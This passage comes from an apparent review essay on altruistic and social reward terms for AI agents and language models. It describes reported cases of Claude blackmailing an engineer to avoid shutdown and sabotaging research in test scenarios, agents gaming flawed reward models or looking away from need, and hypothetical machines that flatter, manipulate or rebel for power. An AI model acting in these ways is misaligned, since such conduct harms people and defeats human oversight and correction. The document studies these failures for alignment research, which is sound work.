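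Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a second network, the internal social reward model. While the caregiver was present, this network learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the current state and action. Most of those rewards were zero, so the training code balanced each batch to include enough of the rare positive ones. When the caregiver left, the network's predictions took the place of the missing reward:

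$$U = R_{\text{task}} + P\,R_{\text{social}} + (1-P)\,R_{\text{internal}}$$

$P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent. With this addition, the learner kept reaching the square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

The learner could also learn new behavior from its internal reward. In another experiment, the caregiver was present only in grids with one obstacle. The learner then trained for 6,000 more episodes in grids with five, using only its internal reward. It did significantly better than a copy that stopped learning when the caregiver left, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a learner that received the caregiver's true reward in the new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a reward model may carry over to new situations more easily than a policy because it only has to evaluate one step at a time, while a policy has to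 get a whole sequence of actions right.

In the experiment closest to using an altruistic reward, a boulder blocked one agent's only path to its goal, and the other agent, the learner, could pick the boulder up and move it. The caregiver rewarded the learner only when the blocked agent reached its goal. When the caregiver left after 2,400 episodes, an ordinary learner stopped helping, but one with the internal reward model kept moving boulders in newly generated grids.

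Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the warm glow that people feel when they help someone. But the learner was still getting the altruistic reward, which its own network now supplied. The ordinary learner stopped helping when its altruistic reward stopped. The experiment is therefore better evidence for keeping an altruistic term in the agent permanently than for using one briefly and hoping that the kindness lasts. The new grids also came from the same generator as the old ones, and the favour needed was always the same, so the results don't show whether the learner values the other agent's success or just values moving boulders out of corridors.

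An internal reward model can also be wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, while the number of goals it reached fell. It had found loops that its reward model mistakenly rated highly. They also point out that a real caregiver would probably praise the learner for moving the boulder, without waiting for the second agent to arrive. A simple learner would then treat moving the boulder as the goal. To avoid this, the learner would have to work out why the caregiver approved.

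### A kindness reward for language models

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model uses those predictions as its reward. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, argues that this mostly shapes how a model appears. If developers also give the model intrinsic motivations such as curiosity or a drive for empowerment, it could learn to look selfless while seeking power. (Misalignment by composition, as in the hallucinating NetHack agents, also came from combining two rewards.) Hewson proposes adding kindness as another intrinsic motivation, which he defines as maximising another individual's reward.

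The model can't observe a person's reward, so Hewson uses projection. He also assumes that the person would write the same messages as the model in the same position. The model's own reward is the sum of a human-feedback reward and an intrinsic reward. His algorithm, Naive Kindness, estimates what the person would receive from both:

1. The model writes a reply to the conversation so far.
2. The training code adds the reply to the conversation, and the model writes the message it expects the person to send next.
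3. The code swaps the names on the messages, so that the person's messages appear under the model's name and the model's under the person's.
4. The code applies the human-feedback reward to the person's predicted message. It applies the intrinsic reward to the model's reply, treated as the response the person received. It then trains the model on the sum.

Swapping places in a conversation requires only swapping names, not the hand-written code that Empathic DQN needed to construct its swapped states. Every reply also gets a score, so the reward isn't sparse.

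Hewson reports no experiments, and the fourth step looks doubtful. Suppose someone asks how to fix a leaking tap, and the model predicts that they will answer, "Thanks, that worked." The human-feedback reward then scores that reply, but it was trained to score assistants' answers, so its score is a poor measure of whether the tap still leaks. A blunt but satisfied "ok" might score lower than a long, polite message saying that the tap still drips. The model also writes both sides of the exchange, so training might make the people it simulates more agreeable without making its own replies kinder. The final step includes only the person's estimated reward, and Hewson gives no weight for combining it with the model's own reward.

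Hewson accepts that people's wishes will often be far from the model's. He expects that training on human feedback also damages the model's ability to take someone else's perspective, and suggests learning the person's reward with parts of the network that have little to do with the model's own behaviour. His algorithm considers only the person in the conversation, who might ask the model to do something unkind to somebody else.

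A more basic difficulty is that kindness is "intrinsic" here only in the engineering sense. A kindness reward would update the network in the same way as human feedback, so if human feedback can produce a model that merely appears kind, a kindness reward could too.

### What sympathy alone might produce

Byrnes starts with how people sometimes come to care about others. He hypothesises that a single circuit deep in the brain produces two kinds of social reward. *Sympathy Reward* is pleasure at the thought that a friend feels good, and displeasure at the thought that a friend feels bad. *Approval Reward* arises when the friend is thinking about oneself, and it leads people to want others to like, admire and credit them. The circuit also produces spite toward enemies, which he would rather leave out of a machine. Sympathy Reward is close to an altruistic term based on the recipient's estimated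 feelings.

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, asks what these rewards would do in a "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns the way the human brain does. He predicts that sympathy alone would produce a machine that ruthlessly maximises pleasure. It might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin, whether or not they wanted it, because its reward depends on how people feel, not on what they choose. He sees a mild form of the same pressure in people, whose sympathy gives them a reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to intervene in a struggle the friend finds meaningful.

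An agent trained with an altruistic reward can also learn to avoid seeing that another agent needs help. Suppose the altruistic term penalises the helper at every step where it believes the parcel robot is stuck. The helper can end the penalty by holding a door for five steps, which lowers its task return by 0.04, or by spending one step turning its camera to the wall, which lowers it by only 0.01. In a simulation, the designer can prevent the helper from gaining by looking away by computing the term from the parcel robot's true state, but a robot in the real world must rely on its own observations.

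People also avoid the discomfort of sympathy in less literal ways. According to Byrnes, they may come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not quite a person, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine. He finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. He attributes this partly to Approval Reward, since people like to think of themselves as compassionate, and partly to anxiety, which makes some thoughts hard to put aside.

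The third danger is that the machine might care about the wrong beings. Slave owners felt too little sympathy for the people they enslaved, and a machine could be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria. It could also spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks that in people, sympathy begins with innate detectors for things like faces and voices, then spreads in ways that depend on culture and on what people want to believe. A designer could build similar detectors into a machine, but would know less about how its sympathy would then spread.

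### Whether approval would help

According to Byrnes, Approval Reward keeps most people from drugging their friends because it makes them take pride in being honest, following norms and respecting others' wishes. People can be motivated by how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, and that motive gives them no reason to manipulate the character into liking them. Byrnes hopes that a machine with similar pride would refrain from pursuing pleasure regardless of the consequences.

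Byrnes has serious doubts about this remedy. A machine that wanted admiration for its own sake might flatter people in the short run and brainwash them in the long run. Appearing honest is also easier to learn than honesty, because people react at once to how someone comes across. And human honesty may depend on some chance of getting caught, which would vanish for a machine far more powerful than the people around it. He believes some forms of pride would survive such an imbalance of power, but he doesn't think this would happen automatically.

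The two rewards also have to stay in balance. A machine that followed social norms but still wanted to maximise pleasure might gradually change the norms until they allowed it to do so. Byrnes reasons that some strength of sympathy between having no effect and overriding everything else should work, but he doesn't know what that strength is. The designer of an ordinary altruistic term faces a similar problem in choosing $b$, but can run a weight sweep and discard the failures, whereas a powerful machine might not allow a second attempt.

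Byrnes also describes a dilemma that bears on whether an altruistic reward should be temporary. If the designer keeps updating the agent from some signal of what is good, the agent will eventually face situations where the signal is wrong, and it will follow the signal anyway. If the designer stops the updates, the agent keeps learning about the world, and the values it acquired earlier may no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes leans toward continuing the updates, as happens in people, but doesn't claim that this solves the problem.

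He would prefer to make a machine honest by having it dislike confusion, hoping it will come to take pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. He admits that nobody would have invented such a convoluted plan without the human example. He expects it to fail, though he thinks the alternatives he has considered are worse.

One commenter proposed making the machine averse to risk instead, so that it would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on seizing power, whatever else it valued. Byrnes replied with an example in which a rival's dangerous AI is about to appear. The machine can rebel, with a 50% chance of getting everything it wants. It can give pleasing advice that won't work and collect $500 today. Or it can give honest advice, which earns the $500 and prevents the disaster only if people accept it. A machine that prefers a sure $500 to a gamble on rebellion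 may, for the same reason, prefer pleasing advice to honest advice. Honest advice is also worse for the machine than rebelling unless people are more than 50% likely to accept the advice. The commenter answered that the rival could be persuaded to use the same training, since the training is cheap.

Another commenter questioned Byrnes's theory of human motives. People envy their friends, feel compassion for wounded enemies and feel guilty about things nobody will ever discover, and none of these obviously fits the two rewards. Byrnes offered an explanation for each, suggesting, for example, that people can feel some fear of being found out even when they are certain they won't be. The commenter couldn't tell whether these explanations came from one consistent model or were added as needed. Byrnes acknowledged the risk of ad hoc additions, described much of his reply as early brainstorming,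 and said he could explain either outcome of most psychology experiments equally well. His account is therefore a useful source of warnings about altruistic rewards, but weak evidence about what such a reward would produce.

### How far trained values carry over in language models

The most direct evidence on whether trained values carry over to new situations comes from large language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the behaviour of Anthropic's language model, Claude, which in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They trained an older version, Claude Sonnet 4, on several sets of example conversations and measured how often it still did such things.

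| Training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The model learned surprisingly little from examples of good behaviour alone, even when the scenarios closely resembled the test. The advice conversations resembled the test much less, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Yet they worked as well as a set 28 times the size, and they also led to better behaviour in a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Another copy of Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without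 that rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on other tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after the constitution training, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The training seems to have attached some of the values to a character that the model doesn't always adopt.

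This training differs from adding an altruistic term in several ways. The models mostly learned by imitating text rather than by earning reward, although Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects. The training code didn't measure benefit to any recipient, and there was no sparse task reward. The tests also measured whether the model avoided harm, and a model can avoid blackmail without caring about the engineer. Still, examples without reasons generalized poorly in these experiments, which suggests a concern about altruistic terms, since they reward an outcome without giving the agent any reason why it is good.

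*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct support for distinguishing how a model is trained from what it learns to value. The researchers trained language models on documents about how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. By the same logic, two helpers could receive the same altruistic reward and come to value different things because they started from different networks.

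*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers already knew how to measure these faults, and a helper's failure to care may not show up until someone thinks of the right test.

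*Interpretability team priorities update*, from Anthropic (Lindsey, 2026), reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Asking a model for its reasons is also becoming less informative, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity. For the helper in the ten-door building, the equivalent would be to check whether its decision to open a door depends on its network's representation of the parcel's destination, or only on the door being closed.
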